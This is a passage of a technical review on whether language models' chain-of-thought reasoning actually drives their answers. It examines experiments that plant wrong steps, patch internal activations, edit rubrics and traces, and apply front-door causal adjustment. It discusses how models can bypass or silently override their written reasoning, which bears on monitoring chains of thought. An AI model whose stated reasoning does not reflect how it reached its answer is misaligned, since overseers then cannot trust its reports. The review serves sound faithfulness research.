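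The open models' poor scores measure what a model can report, not whether planted text disturbs its reasoning. G. and Lindsey found that these reports depend on a separate pathway. They asked the Llama model whether its reply had a planted opening, and replaced the values it had stored while reading the user's request. When the new values came from a request that matched the planted topic, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of five subject areas, and to 0.16 in the fifth. The part of the change in stored values that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict. So a model's entropy can respond to foreign text whether or not the model can report that the text is foreign.

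### Changing a number in 256 additions

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tested directly whether planting a wrong step changes how a model computes the next one. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and sums such as 204 + 443. The model's usual working adds the second number in parts: 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647. They used the same wording for 256 such sums, so that only the numbers differed.

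The first experiment replaced one number in the chain and recorded the model's next number. For example, if the second 604 is changed to 404, a model that uses it should write 444 next, while a model that ignores it should still write 644. Averaged over five steps, the model wrote the number implied by the change 39.3% of the time, and for the step in this example the rate was 21.1%. Even when the model just had to copy the finished total into the sentence "So the sum is", it copied the altered number only about half the time.

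The second experiment let the model write the rest of the chain. Two people sorted 60 continuations into four kinds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted all 3,072:

| Kind of continuation | What the model writes | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Recovery | Adds a step that makes up for the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Carries the error along, then gives the right total anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |
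| Follow-through | Carries the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |

The 60 continuations came from only five sums, so the second column of percentages is more reliable. Claude agreed with the people on 57 of the 60, but Kang and colleagues had adjusted Claude's instructions using those same 60 until it did.

Recovery and override have been taken as signs that the model is justifying an answer it already has. The case for override is good. In one chain, the working reaches 601 for 148 + 753, but the next sentence gives the correct total, 901, which must have come from somewhere other than the line before. The case for recovery is less clear. After an experimenter changed the 100 in 252 + 100 to 500, the model wrote 252 + 500 − 325. It could find the 325 without knowing the final answer, by subtracting 175, the number in the question, from 500, so this could be ordinary calculation starting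 from the changed number.

Correction is also ambiguous, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may have checked the line itself or compared it with an answer it had already computed. They also object to Lanham and colleagues' added-mistake test because correcting a mistake and following it through can both be signs that a model uses its working, but only following it through changes the answer.

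### Two copies of the same number

An additional test in the paper's appendix suggests that the model uses its running total more than the rate of 21.1% might indicate. Each running total appears twice, once as the result of one addition and once at the start of the next, and the first experiment changed only the second copy.

| Numbers changed | Next total follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 604 only | 9.4% |
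| Second 604 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

With both copies changed, the chain contains 204 + 400 = 404, which is false and contradicts the question. The model still continued with 444 every time, so a wrong sum was not enough to make it continue differently, whereas a disagreement between two neighboring copies was.

The final answer is also overdetermined. Changing the last number in the chain never affected it, but changing both that number and the total in the preceding sentence affected it 99.2% of the time. The rates for changing each copy alone add up to only about 30%, so the model doesn't simply pick one copy when the two disagree. Kang and colleagues infer that it usually falls back on a third source, probably the original numbers and the total they must lead to.

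Part of the fallback seems to come from the chain. Changing the second copy and both earlier places where the chain sets out the addition of the hundreds raised the rate from 21.1% to 58.8%.

So the low rate in the first experiment depends on what counts as the step. Forcing only one copy of the running total makes it contradict the other copies, which hardly ever happens in an ordinary run. If the step is the running total itself, the experimenter has to change it everywhere it appears, and by that test the next line depends on it completely.

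### Patching layers and freezing attention

Kang and colleagues then used activation patching at the same step. They kept the text unchanged and, at one chosen layer, replaced the model's internal values at the second copy with those from a run with a different number. Patching at layers 5 to 19 mostly led the model to produce the number implied by the change, while patching earlier or later mostly led it to produce the original number.

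One proposed explanation is that the early layers check the chain for inconsistencies, so a change made after the check goes undetected. A very late change fails because the network has already determined its output. Patching the middle layers may also work for another reason, which is that the values at a token there already include information from the preceding text. In the run that supplied the patched values, both copies of the total agreed, so the patch may transfer the information that they agree as well as the number.

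The most striking result concerns attention, the part of the network that determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. Kang and colleagues recorded the attention patterns from 20 other sums and imposed them on the 256 altered chains:

| Attention pattern | Next total follows the change |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from runs with an altered number | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from untouched runs | 73.3% |

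When given the attention pattern from an unaltered run, the model used the altered number more than three times as often as it did without this intervention. This suggests that the model uses the second copy of the running total in ordinary runs, and that the contradiction shifts its attention elsewhere.

But freezing attention is itself a fairly disruptive intervention, because it forces the network to combine information along routes computed for different text. The middle row of the table is a partial control for this. Both frozen conditions impose a pattern from another sum, yet the rate is 14.7% in one and 73.3% in the other. Freezing alone therefore does not raise the rate, which depends on whether the pattern came from an altered run.

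The control doesn't rule out damage, and Kang and colleagues say that imposing attention patterns generally causes some. At the first addition, the frozen patterns made the model produce roughly random numbers near the two expected ones. At the sentence that states the total, both frozen patterns made the model follow the change less often than it did with free attention, which is the opposite of what Kang and colleagues' account predicts. They suggest that the original total has more routes to the output there, so it survives the damage better. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

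The experiment shows that attention at this one step differs between altered and untouched runs, and that this difference affects the output. The exact share of ordinary runs that rely on the second copy remains unknown, because the 73.3% figure also reflects any disruption caused by the freezing.

Kang and colleagues also tried to find how the network registers the problem. They used an internal direction that other researchers had found makes models go back over their reasoning, and took it to represent doubt. Subtracting this direction at layer 12 raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no effect. But the direction was almost unrelated to the average difference between altered and untouched runs, so subtracting it may make the model rely more on the text in general without undoing the effect of the alteration. They call these results inconclusive.

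The pattern may also be specific to the format. With other instructions, or with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, most steps followed the change either nearly always or nearly never. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern across layers in one of these settings.

### How often models recover from a forced error

The model could do all the additions easily, so it didn't have to rely on the forced step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* measures how the effect of an error changes as tasks get harder for the model. It plants an error in a chain that had led to a correct answer, deletes everything after the error, and lets the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then answered incorrectly in 3.9% of runs on GSM8K, 22.3% on the exam questions of MMLU, and 40.9% on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of error mattered much less than the task. Wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5%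 of runs on BBH's multistep arithmetic, while errors in words led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of runs on GSM8K.

A wrong answer doesn't always mean the model used the planted step. In one group of BBH runs that a keyword rule had classed as following the error, two people judged that 40% had ignored it. Runs that end correctly are even harder to interpret. The share classed as silently bypassing the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the model that classified them, and the rest were counted as corrections. Two people who read 500 of the continuations agreed almost perfectly, and they found more bypassing and less correction than the main classification.

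Training also affects how well a model recovers from planted errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning (2025)*, such errors lowered success rates by an average of 78.1% for models with under 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1. R1, which its developers had trained to reason at length, was much better at recovering.

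The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from most of the edits to their reasoning. Sentences expressing doubt became more frequent right after an edit and fell back to their usual level within about five sentences. Two of the larger models still solved over 99% of the problems after five forced wrong steps with some of their own reasoning in between.

In one experiment they edited a chain 30% of the way through and had a different model continue it. The table gives the share of problems with at least five correct answers in eight continuations:

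| Model that continued the chain | Chain by DeepSeek 1.5B | Chain by Llama 8B | Chain by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Recovery depends almost entirely on which model continues the chain. The smallest model did slightly worse with its own chains than with the other models' chains. These models do not need to be familiar with the writing to recover, which agrees with what Napa and colleagues found about detection.

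### What follows from a changed or unchanged answer

Forcing a step is still a good way to find out what the model will do if that text appears at that point. The result includes every reaction to the text, whether the model uses its content, treats it as a sign of a careless writer, or goes back to check.

To attribute a changed answer to the step's content, an experimenter has to separate the effect of that content from those other reactions. One way is to look at which wrong answer appears. If "0 + 4 = 5" leads to 657, the model has probably used the 5, since a general expectation of errors would produce many different wrong totals. Another way is to plant an equally obvious error in the control arm, at a point where it cannot affect the result. In the example with two kinds of writer, both arms would then contain one error, so the model would infer the same writer in each and the spurious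 23-point effect would vanish.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A model could copy the middle digit from its tens line whenever that line agrees with the question, and otherwise add the digits again. It would get the digit from the line in every ordinary run, yet forcing the line to any wrong value would not change the answer, because the wrong value would trigger the second calculation. The causal effect of the forced change really is zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model did not use the line in the original run.

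Replacements the model might have written itself, such as those Macar and colleagues obtained by resampling, are less likely to trigger this kind of fallback. But they don't solve the problem for the tens line, because a wrong line contradicts the question even if the model wrote it.

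## Forcing a step whose correct consequence is known, in text and inside the network

When the forced line "0 + 4 = 5" leads to 657, the wrong total is evidence that the model used the 5. Many experiments would put any other wrong total, such as 312, in the same category of "changed answer", though the edit may only have disrupted the calculation. In a stricter test, the experimenter decides in advance which answer should follow from the forced step and counts only that one.

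### Why the predicted answer matters

Suppose an intervention does nothing except confuse the model in 30% of runs, and a confused model picks evenly among the other possible answers. With K possible answers, the predicted one appears by accident in a share

0.30 / (K − 1)

of runs. There are 900 three-digit totals, so for the column sum this is 0.03%. On a yes-or-no question it is the full 30%. A predicted answer is therefore strong evidence only when the model has many answers to choose from.

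*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines whether a looped transformer, which reuses the same layers, relies on a hidden intermediate sum, a + b. In one test, the researchers erased the internal directions that encode the answer and then inserted a different value for a + b. The erasure alone changed the answer digit in about 68% of pairs, while inserting the new sum had no clear effect. Someone who only counted changed answers would have wrongly attributed the erasure's effect to the new sum.

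### Rubrics, queries and traces

To predict an answer, the experimenter needs a rule that leads from the step to the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four tasks in which the model first writes structured working, M, and a fixed rule, C, computes the decision from M. If the experimenter changes M to M*, the decision should become C(M*).

| Task | What the model writes first | Decision | Examples |
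|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, grading chemistry answers | 6 to 8 rubric items marked true or false | The number of true items | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC, checking claims | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions | Supported or refuted | 178 |
| TabFact, checking statements about tables | A database-style query | True or false | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval, running short Python functions | The value of each variable, line by line | The function's output | 788 |

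They tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token. They put the edited working at the start of the model's reply, followed by a label such as "Final grade:". The model could then write only the decision, so it could not use later steps to correct an error.

When the model's working was correct, the experimenters introduced an error, which they call a counterfactual edit. When the working was wrong, they replaced it with the correct version. As an example of a counterfactual edit, take a function that adds 1 to its input and returns double the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. If y is changed to 7, the correct output becomes 14.

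Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues conclude that editing the working changes a right answer more reliably than it corrects a wrong one. But corrections apply only to questions where the model had already made a mistake, and these may be harder than the questions used for counterfactual edits. A successful correction is also weaker evidence that the model uses its working, because the corrected working agrees with the question and the model could get the right decision from the question alone.

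### What the strong score counts

Somov and colleagues first check whether the model's decision matches its own working, and then whether its new decision matches the edited working. Their strong score is the share of cases that pass both checks. They subtract it from the share that pass before the edit, and treat the difference as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Averaged over the 12 models, the results are as follows, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

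| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after it | Both | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 |

The gap is the share of cases that pass before the edit and fail after it, so it cannot be negative. It does not count cases that fail before the edit and pass after it. On RiceChem, Qwen-3 8B was consistent in 63% of cases before the edit, 71% after it and 52% both times. This means 11% of cases passed only before the edit and 19% passed only after it. The gap is 11 points, even though the model was consistent with the edited rubrics more often than with its own.

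Even a model that is equally consistent before and after will usually show a gap. If it passes each check independently with probability p, the gap is p(1 − p), which can be as large as 25 percentage points.

In one of the paper's worked examples, Qwen-3 8B marked four of eight rubric items true but gave a grade of 6. After the experimenters supplied the correct rubric, with two true items, it gave a 2. The model followed the edit exactly, but the case fails the strong score because the model miscounted in its first grade. Somov and colleagues also miscount when they describe the first rubric as supporting a 6.

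Comparing consistency before and after the edit is more informative. Consistency falls by about 15 points on AVeriTeC and 16 on CRUXEval, but by only 5 on RiceChem, and it rises by 19 on TabFact. The rise on TabFact probably has little to do with faithfulness. Three of the smallest models scored between 0% and 11% before the edit on a decision with two options, far worse than guessing, so many of their queries probably could not run.

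The best evidence that models bypass their chain of thought comes from CRUXEval, where the output can take many values. The smallest Qwen model was consistent in 26% of cases both before and after the edit, while the largest fell from 74% to 17%. A stronger model can work out the output from the code, which is still in the prompt.

### When the evidence contradicts the rubric

It is less clear that such a model is unfaithful. The function in the example returns 8 for an input of 3, whatever someone has written in the trace. The standard prompt is an instruction to simulate Python, with no mention that anyone might alter the model's working, so a model that answers 8 has done what the user asked.

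The experiment still measures how strongly the prompt directly influences the answer when the prompt and the working disagree. It does not show how the model reached 8 when they agreed because, as with the tens line, a model may use its working until that working looks wrong. Cox and colleagues mention a related argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that a chain can be faithful even if the question affects the answer by some other route, and unfaithful even if the question affects the answer only through the chain.

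None of this matters to a teacher who corrects a rubric item and wants the grade to change. If the model still grades by its own reading of the student's answer, it has failed. The word "faithful" is used both for whether a model follows an edit and for whether its written reasoning describes its computation, but these are separate questions.

Telling the model which source to trust helps separate unfaithfulness from a choice between conflicting sources. Somov and colleagues added instructions saying that the reasoning might have been altered and that the model should follow it anyway. They conclude, mainly from two models with 8 billion parameters, that this has limited effect, but their full results show that larger models often responded well. With the strongest instruction, consistency after the edit on AVeriTeC rose from 57% to 73% for Qwen-3 14B, from 60% to 84% for Qwen-3 32B and from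 74% to 85% for Llama-3.1 70B. At least some of the apparent unfaithfulness was therefore a choice between sources. On CRUXEval the instruction made little difference for most models.

It also seems to have left the scoring program unable to parse replies from the largest model, Qwen3-235B. The model's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 40% to 0%, which is hardly possible otherwise when there are only two verdicts to choose from.

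### Handing the rule to a tool

Somov and colleagues also had the models pass their working to a program that applies the rule. The gap between the first check and the strong score then fell below 3 points for most model-task pairs. They infer that much of the original gap arose because models find the rule hard to apply. For CRUXEval, they infer instead that the models had been bypassing the trace.

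We can't distinguish between these explanations from this result, because the tool removes both the difficulty and the shortcut. The model only has to copy the edited working into a tool call, and the tool doesn't receive the question. Another explanation is possible on AVeriTeC, because the prompt tells the model to base its verdict on the checklist but not how to combine the answers.

The tool works as engineering, since editing the rubric reliably changes the decision. But it also makes the decision depend on any mistake the model makes in its working. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval.

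The last method was preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely. Here the better reply followed the edited working and the worse one kept the original decision. For Qwen-3 8B, the strong score rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem and from 30% to 37% on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC it stayed at about 30%, although accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. The gap was again a poor guide on RiceChem. It grew from 11 to 13 points even though the model's behavior improved, because consistency before the edit also rose, from 63% to 86%.

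### Swapping a name inside the network

The same kind of prediction is possible when the experimenter changes internal values instead of text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used chains of lookups among made-up names. A short version might read:

- The friend of Blick is Dorn.
- The boss of Dorn is Fesk.
- The boss of Hulm is Trav.

When asked for the boss of Blick's friend, the model first writes the friend's name, Dorn, then the name of Dorn's boss, Fesk, and answers Fesk. If the first step were Hulm instead, the answer should be Trav, who is Hulm's boss. Since the names are invented, the model can't know the answer from its training, and confusion alone would rarely produce Trav.

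Their questions needed two to six lookups. For each step, they did the following:

1. They changed one fact in the prompt, for instance making Hulm the friend of Blick, and let the model write its chain.
2. They recorded the internal values at one layer where the model wrote "Hulm".
3. They reran the original prompt and chain, and inserted those values where the model had written "Dorn".
4. They let the model continue and checked whether it answered "Trav".

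They also ran a text version, in which they replaced "Dorn" with "Hulm" in the chain, cut everything after it and let the model continue. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Intervention | Runs that end in the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Replace the name in the text | 88.2% |
| Patch the step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Insert the same values at a random place | 8.9% to 12.5% |
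| Patch the fact in the prompt instead of the step | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

The comparison with random places shows that the location of a patch matters. Still, about one in ten patches at random places produced the predicted answer, much more than random damage would with invented names. The inserted values carry the new name, and the model evidently sometimes uses it even from the wrong place.

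Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83% from patching the prompt as the most any intervention could achieve, but the text edit exceeded it. They also report that patching the step reached about 96% of the prompt-patching result, while their printed numbers give 93%.

Patching stopped working by layer 20 of the model's 36, probably because information about the name had already been copied to later tokens.

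### A token at every layer, or one layer of a token

Of the same 851 steps, 111 led to the predicted answer only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its written steps. They suggest that a changed answer after a text edit may only mean the model reread a transcript that no longer makes sense.

But a model uses any step by rereading the transcript. Confusion can't easily explain the extra successes either, because the text edit also had to produce the predicted answer. A better explanation is that the two interventions force different variables.

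*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives the relevant equations. In simplified form, with h for the internal values at position i and layer l,

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = F( h₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ ),

where hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ represents the token itself. Each layer at a later position reads the values that the layer below holds at earlier positions.

A text edit changes hᵢ⁽⁰⁾, and so changes what later tokens receive from this position at every layer. A patch at layer 8 changes only hᵢ⁽⁸⁾ and whatever the network computes from it, so in their first eight layers later tokens still receive information from "Dorn". Patching every layer at once with values from a run on the edited text would reproduce the text edit exactly.

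The right figure is therefore 88.2% for one question and 76.9% for another. Someone monitoring chains of thought wants to know whether changing the written step would change the answer, and the text edit measures that directly. The patch helps show where in the network the model reads the step, though a low score at one layer may only mean that the model reads it at other layers.

The gap between the two tests may come entirely from the last step. That step states the final answer, so forcing it tests only whether the model copies a name. It makes up half of the steps in questions with two lookups, where the gap was 20.2 points, and a sixth of the steps in questions with six, where the gap was 6.6 points. A gap of about 41 points at the last step and none elsewhere would fit both figures, and would give about 10 points overall, close to the 11.4 observed. A model may copy names mainly from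 the early layers, which a patch at layer 8 does not change. Separate results for each step would test this guess.

### Longer chains in a smaller model

Qwen3-1.7B reached the predicted answer less often, in 54.8% of patches at its best middle layer. Its rate fell from 68.4% on questions with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that the smaller model's steps become decorative as problems get harder.

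But to reach the predicted answer, a model has to use the forced step and then get every later lookup right, starting from a new name. Suppose a model relies completely on its steps and gets each lookup right 80% of the time. Averaged over the possible positions of the forced step, it would reach the predicted answer in 90% of cases with two lookups and 61% with six.

The smaller model does make many mistakes. Only 120 of its 250 original runs were correct and properly formatted, compared with 224 for the larger model. Its text-edit score stayed 9 to 19 points above its patching score, so the text-edit score must also have fallen, from at least 77% to at most 49%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane required a correct answer in the original run but mention no such requirement for the run with the changed fact. Keeping only the cases where the model also solves the changed problem would separate poor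 lookups from unused steps.

### Why patching did better on additions

In the additions that Kang and colleagues studied, by contrast, changing one copy of the running total in the text affected the next number in only 21.1% of runs, whereas patching the middle layers usually affected it. This is evidence against the claim that text edits generally overstate reliance.

The difference probably comes from what surrounds the forced value. In the additions, the text edit left a contradictory copy of the total right beside the altered one. The patch came from a consistent run, so it may have avoided this conflict. In the lookups, the altered name contradicted only a fact further up in the prompt, and the model still followed the altered name 88.2% of the time. A patch had little conflict to avoid there, and it left the original name in the lower layers.

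An extra experiment by Kang and colleagues supports this account of the additions. They patched all layers up to a given one instead of that layer alone, and got very similar results. The original number in the lower layers therefore had little influence on later tokens. The results depended instead on the values further up coming from a run without a conflict.

Running the same experiment on the lookups would test the other half of the explanation. If patching layers 0 to 8 together raised the rate from 77% to about 88%, the name left in the lower layers would explain the gap. If the rate stayed at 77%, something else would have to be the cause, such as swapped names that don't line up because their lengths differ.

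For the additions, one could take the patch from a run in which the two copies disagree. A low success rate would confirm that the patch normally works because it comes from a consistent run. For the lookups, one could write each name twice and alter only one copy. If conflict between the copies weakens text edits, text edits should then do worse than patches, as they did in the additions.

The models also differ. GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the additions, often detected a planted error, but smaller models may not. *The Validation Gap* (2025) tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on judging arithmetic solutions with the same wrong number in the working and the final answer. They were right in only 3% to 41% of cases. Adding internal values from a later layer, where the correct result is present, to an early layer improved accuracy considerably in three of the four. These models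 seem to compute the correct result too late to use it for checking. A small model may therefore follow a text edit partly because it fails to detect the contradiction.

Counting only the most probable answer can exaggerate all these differences. Kang and colleagues found that the original number and the number implied by the change often both had substantial probability in the same run. When the two are almost equally probable, a slightly stronger intervention can reverse many answers.

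### When the predicted answer never appears

A patch that never produces the predicted answer is hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to switch the carry in a column addition between 0 and 1, using sums in which this should change exactly one digit of the answer. The researchers could read the carry from the model's internal values, but their patch did not produce the complete predicted answer on any of 64 pairs of sums. They note that the model may not represent a carry the way they assumed, or that they may have intervened in the wrong place.

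A positive control, an intervention that should work if the test can detect anything, can narrow this down. In one test in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, changing the supposed running total at the end of a sentence did nothing. But replacing the entire internal state there changed the answer in only 0.1% of pairs, whereas replacing the token for b changed it in 91%. The model was reading b from b's own token and not from the end of the sentence, so the failed patch could not show whether a running total existed there.

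### Measuring damage against a control

Some patching studies do not predict an answer at all. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, take internal values from a run without a chain of thought and insert them at the positions of the chain. They measure how far the log probability of a reference answer falls. To allow for general damage, they repeat this at an equal number of random positions outside the chain. With Δ for each fall, counted as zero if the probability rises, their CoT Mediation Index at a given layer is

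CMI = max(0, Δ_chain − Δ_control) / (Δ_chain + Δ_control).

The index is set to zero if both falls are tiny, and its denominator is kept from becoming too small. If the fall is 3 at the chain and 1 at the random positions, the index is 0.5.

Falls of 0.3 and 0.1 also give 0.5 if they clear those thresholds, so the index does not measure the size of the chain's effect. The control can also remove a real effect. If the random positions include parts of the question that the model needs, Δ_control measures reliance on the question as well as damage, and a model that depended equally on the question and the chain could score zero.

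On 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, average scores across layers were low for all 11 models. Phi-mini-MoE-instruct had the highest, at 0.123. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082 and the larger phi-4 scored 0.0065, a difference Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's training in reasoning. The published table's rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical values in every column, so at least one is probably a mistake.

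Qwen3-4B scored exactly zero at every layer, although it followed 76.9% of the patched lookup steps. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.0555, so the two studies also rank these models in opposite orders. The tasks could explain this, since a model can often answer a StrategyQA question from what it already knows, whereas the lookups involve invented names and up to six steps. The measures could also explain it, since one records a loss of probability relative to a control and the other records a specific new answer.

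Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove that a model bypasses its chain, because at a late layer other positions may already have copied the relevant information. This cannot fully explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which also scored zero at the early layers. Running both tests on the same questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks.

### Steps that are vectors

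In some models, the reasoning steps are internal vectors instead of text. Coconut trains a model to use its last internal state as the input for its next step, without converting it to a word. CODI trains a model to reason in such vectors while matching some internal states of a teacher that reasons in text. An experimenter can overwrite one of these vectors, but there is no obvious equivalent of changing a 4 to a 5 in written reasoning.

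Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one of six vectors to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and counted how often the final answer changed:

do(hₜ = 0).

On GSM8K, several models changed their answers in 10% to 20% of cases or more, depending on the step. On commonsense questions, the rate was mostly below 10%. Models trained with Coconut generally changed their answers more often than those trained with CODI.

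The model still processes a vector of zeros, so it isn't quite an absent step, and it isn't a wrong intermediate result either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Without a predicted answer, they can't tell whether the model lost information it needed or just reacted badly to a strange input. Their count also includes wrong answers that became right.

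They therefore compared zeros with five other replacements, including the average vector for all steps, the average for that step, and the original vector with random noise added. The same steps tended to matter most whichever replacement was used, but weaker replacements changed fewer answers. Removing a step therefore has no single effect, just as expressing doubt has none, and the ranking of steps is more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

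Li and colleagues also traced how changing one step affects the answer distribution read out at each later step. In text chains, the change mostly affected the next step, while in vector chains its influence often skipped ahead, sometimes straight to the last step. But they represent a text step by the last-layer state of its final token. In an ordinary transformer, later tokens don't attend to that state, which is used only to choose the next token. In Coconut, the same state is the whole input to the next step. Overwriting it therefore changes much less of a text step than of a vector step, which could explain part of the difference.

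An experimenter can give a vector a meaning by taking it from another run. For vector reasoning, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes corrupting an input so that the model fails, then restoring selected internal values from a run in which it succeeded. If the model uses those values, it should give the correct answer, which damage alone is unlikely to produce. If the vectors came from a different problem, it should give a particular wrong answer, as in the lookups. The experimenter still doesn't have to know how the vector encodes its content, only which run it came from and what should follow if the model uses it.

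## Using the chain of thought to correct for an unmeasured confounder

The experiments described so far change a chain of thought, or the internal values behind it, to find out what the chain does. Another group of methods uses the chain to improve the model's answers. These methods assume that biases from the training data distort the answers, that nobody can measure these biases, and that the chain still makes it possible to remove their influence. They take this idea from Pearl's front-door criterion.

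### The front-door criterion

Suppose X affects Y, but a confounder U influences both and nobody has data on it, so adjusting for it is impossible. Pearl's solution uses a mediator M between X and Y. It also uses the idea of a back-door path, a route between two variables that starts with an arrow into the first, such as X ← U → Y. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, give Pearl's three conditions:

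1. M lies on every directed path from X to Y, so X affects Y only through M.
2. No back-door path from X to M is open.
3. Holding X fixed blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The effect of X is then

P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(m | x) · [ Σ P(y | x′, m) · P(x′) ],

where the outer sum runs over the values m of the mediator and the inner sum over the values x′ of X.

The first factor is the effect of X on M, which we can estimate directly from the data because nothing confounds it. The bracketed term is the effect of M on Y. The hidden variable U confounds this effect only along the path M ← X ← U → Y, and adjusting for X blocks that path. Since X affects Y only through M, combining the two effects gives the whole effect of X on Y without using U.

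Fulcher and colleagues studied a maternal health program in Zanzibar where health workers advise pregnant women how much to save for the delivery. In a simplified version with invented numbers, half the women are poor, but nobody records which. Pregnancies are high-risk for 80% of poor women and 20% of the others. Health workers recommend a large amount to 90% of high-risk women and 10% of low-risk women, who learn of their risk only from this advice. A large recommendation raises the share who save enough from 20% to 40% among poor women, and from 60% to 80% among the others. The records then look like this:

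| Share who save enough | Small recommendation | Large recommendation | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 28% | 48% | 46% |
| Low risk | 52% | 72% | 54% |
| Average of the two rows | 40% | 60% | |

High risk seems to lower saving by 8 percentage points, because more of the high-risk women are poor. The formula uses the bottom row and gives 0.9 · 60% + 0.1 · 40% = 58% for high risk and 0.1 · 60% + 0.9 · 40% = 42% for low risk. This 16-point increase matches the true effect, since high risk makes a large recommendation 80 points more likely and a large recommendation raises saving by 20 points.

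The front-door criterion is sufficient but not necessary for the front-door formula to hold. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives weaker conditions that also suffice, so when one of the original conditions fails, we still have to work out what the formula gives.

### Sampling, clustering and weighting chains

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, apply the criterion to language models. The prompt is X, the chain of thought is M, the answer is Y, and U stands for biases from the training text, such as an association between certain phrases and certain answers. Their algorithm has four steps:

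1. Sample 40 chains for the question.
2. Convert the chains to vectors, sort them into eight clusters, and keep the chain nearest each cluster's center. Its weight is the share of the 40 chains in its cluster, which estimates P(m | x).
3. For each of the eight chains, find training examples with similar wrong reasoning. Show the model these examples with both the wrong and the correct reasoning, and have it improve the chain and answer, ten times. The share of each answer estimates the bracket in the formula.
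4. Multiply these shares by the weights, add them up, and choose the answer with the highest total.

In one example, a merchant can buy $5,000 of jewelry, which will gain 2.5%, or $8,000 of gadgets, which will gain 1.2%. The larger profit is $125. Of the 40 chains, 19 answered 96 and 18 answered 125, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. The algorithm gives 125 a total of 0.755 and 96 a total of 0.1725.

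Most of this reversal happened in the clustering. Only 45% of all the chains gave a profit of $125, but the chains kept from six of the eight clusters gave that answer, and those clusters have a combined weight of 0.825. Many chains with other answers must therefore have been in clusters represented by a correct chain. The third step slightly lowered the score for $125, which would have been 0.825 using the eight kept chains' own answers.

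The method beat majority voting on all seven datasets with all three models. With LLaMA-3, it raised accuracy from 82.4% to 88.0% on GSM8K and from 56.6% to 62.8% on algebra problems. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.7% on sentiment questions altered to mislead a model, but fell from 80.6% to 79.8% on the original questions. One would expect this pattern if the method made the model rely less on misleading cues.

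### Retrieved passages and stereotypes

Three later methods adapt this approach. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers questions that come with reference passages. In its graph, the passages influence both the question and the chain, which opens a back-door path, so the paper uses a conditional version of the criterion that also holds the passages fixed. The method replaces important names in the passages and samples new chains. Among the new chains that resemble an original one, it counts how often the answer changes, and it uses this share as the probability of the answer in the formula. The share may be a sensible way to choose an answer, but it measures how sensitive the answer is to the passages rather than the probability in the formula.

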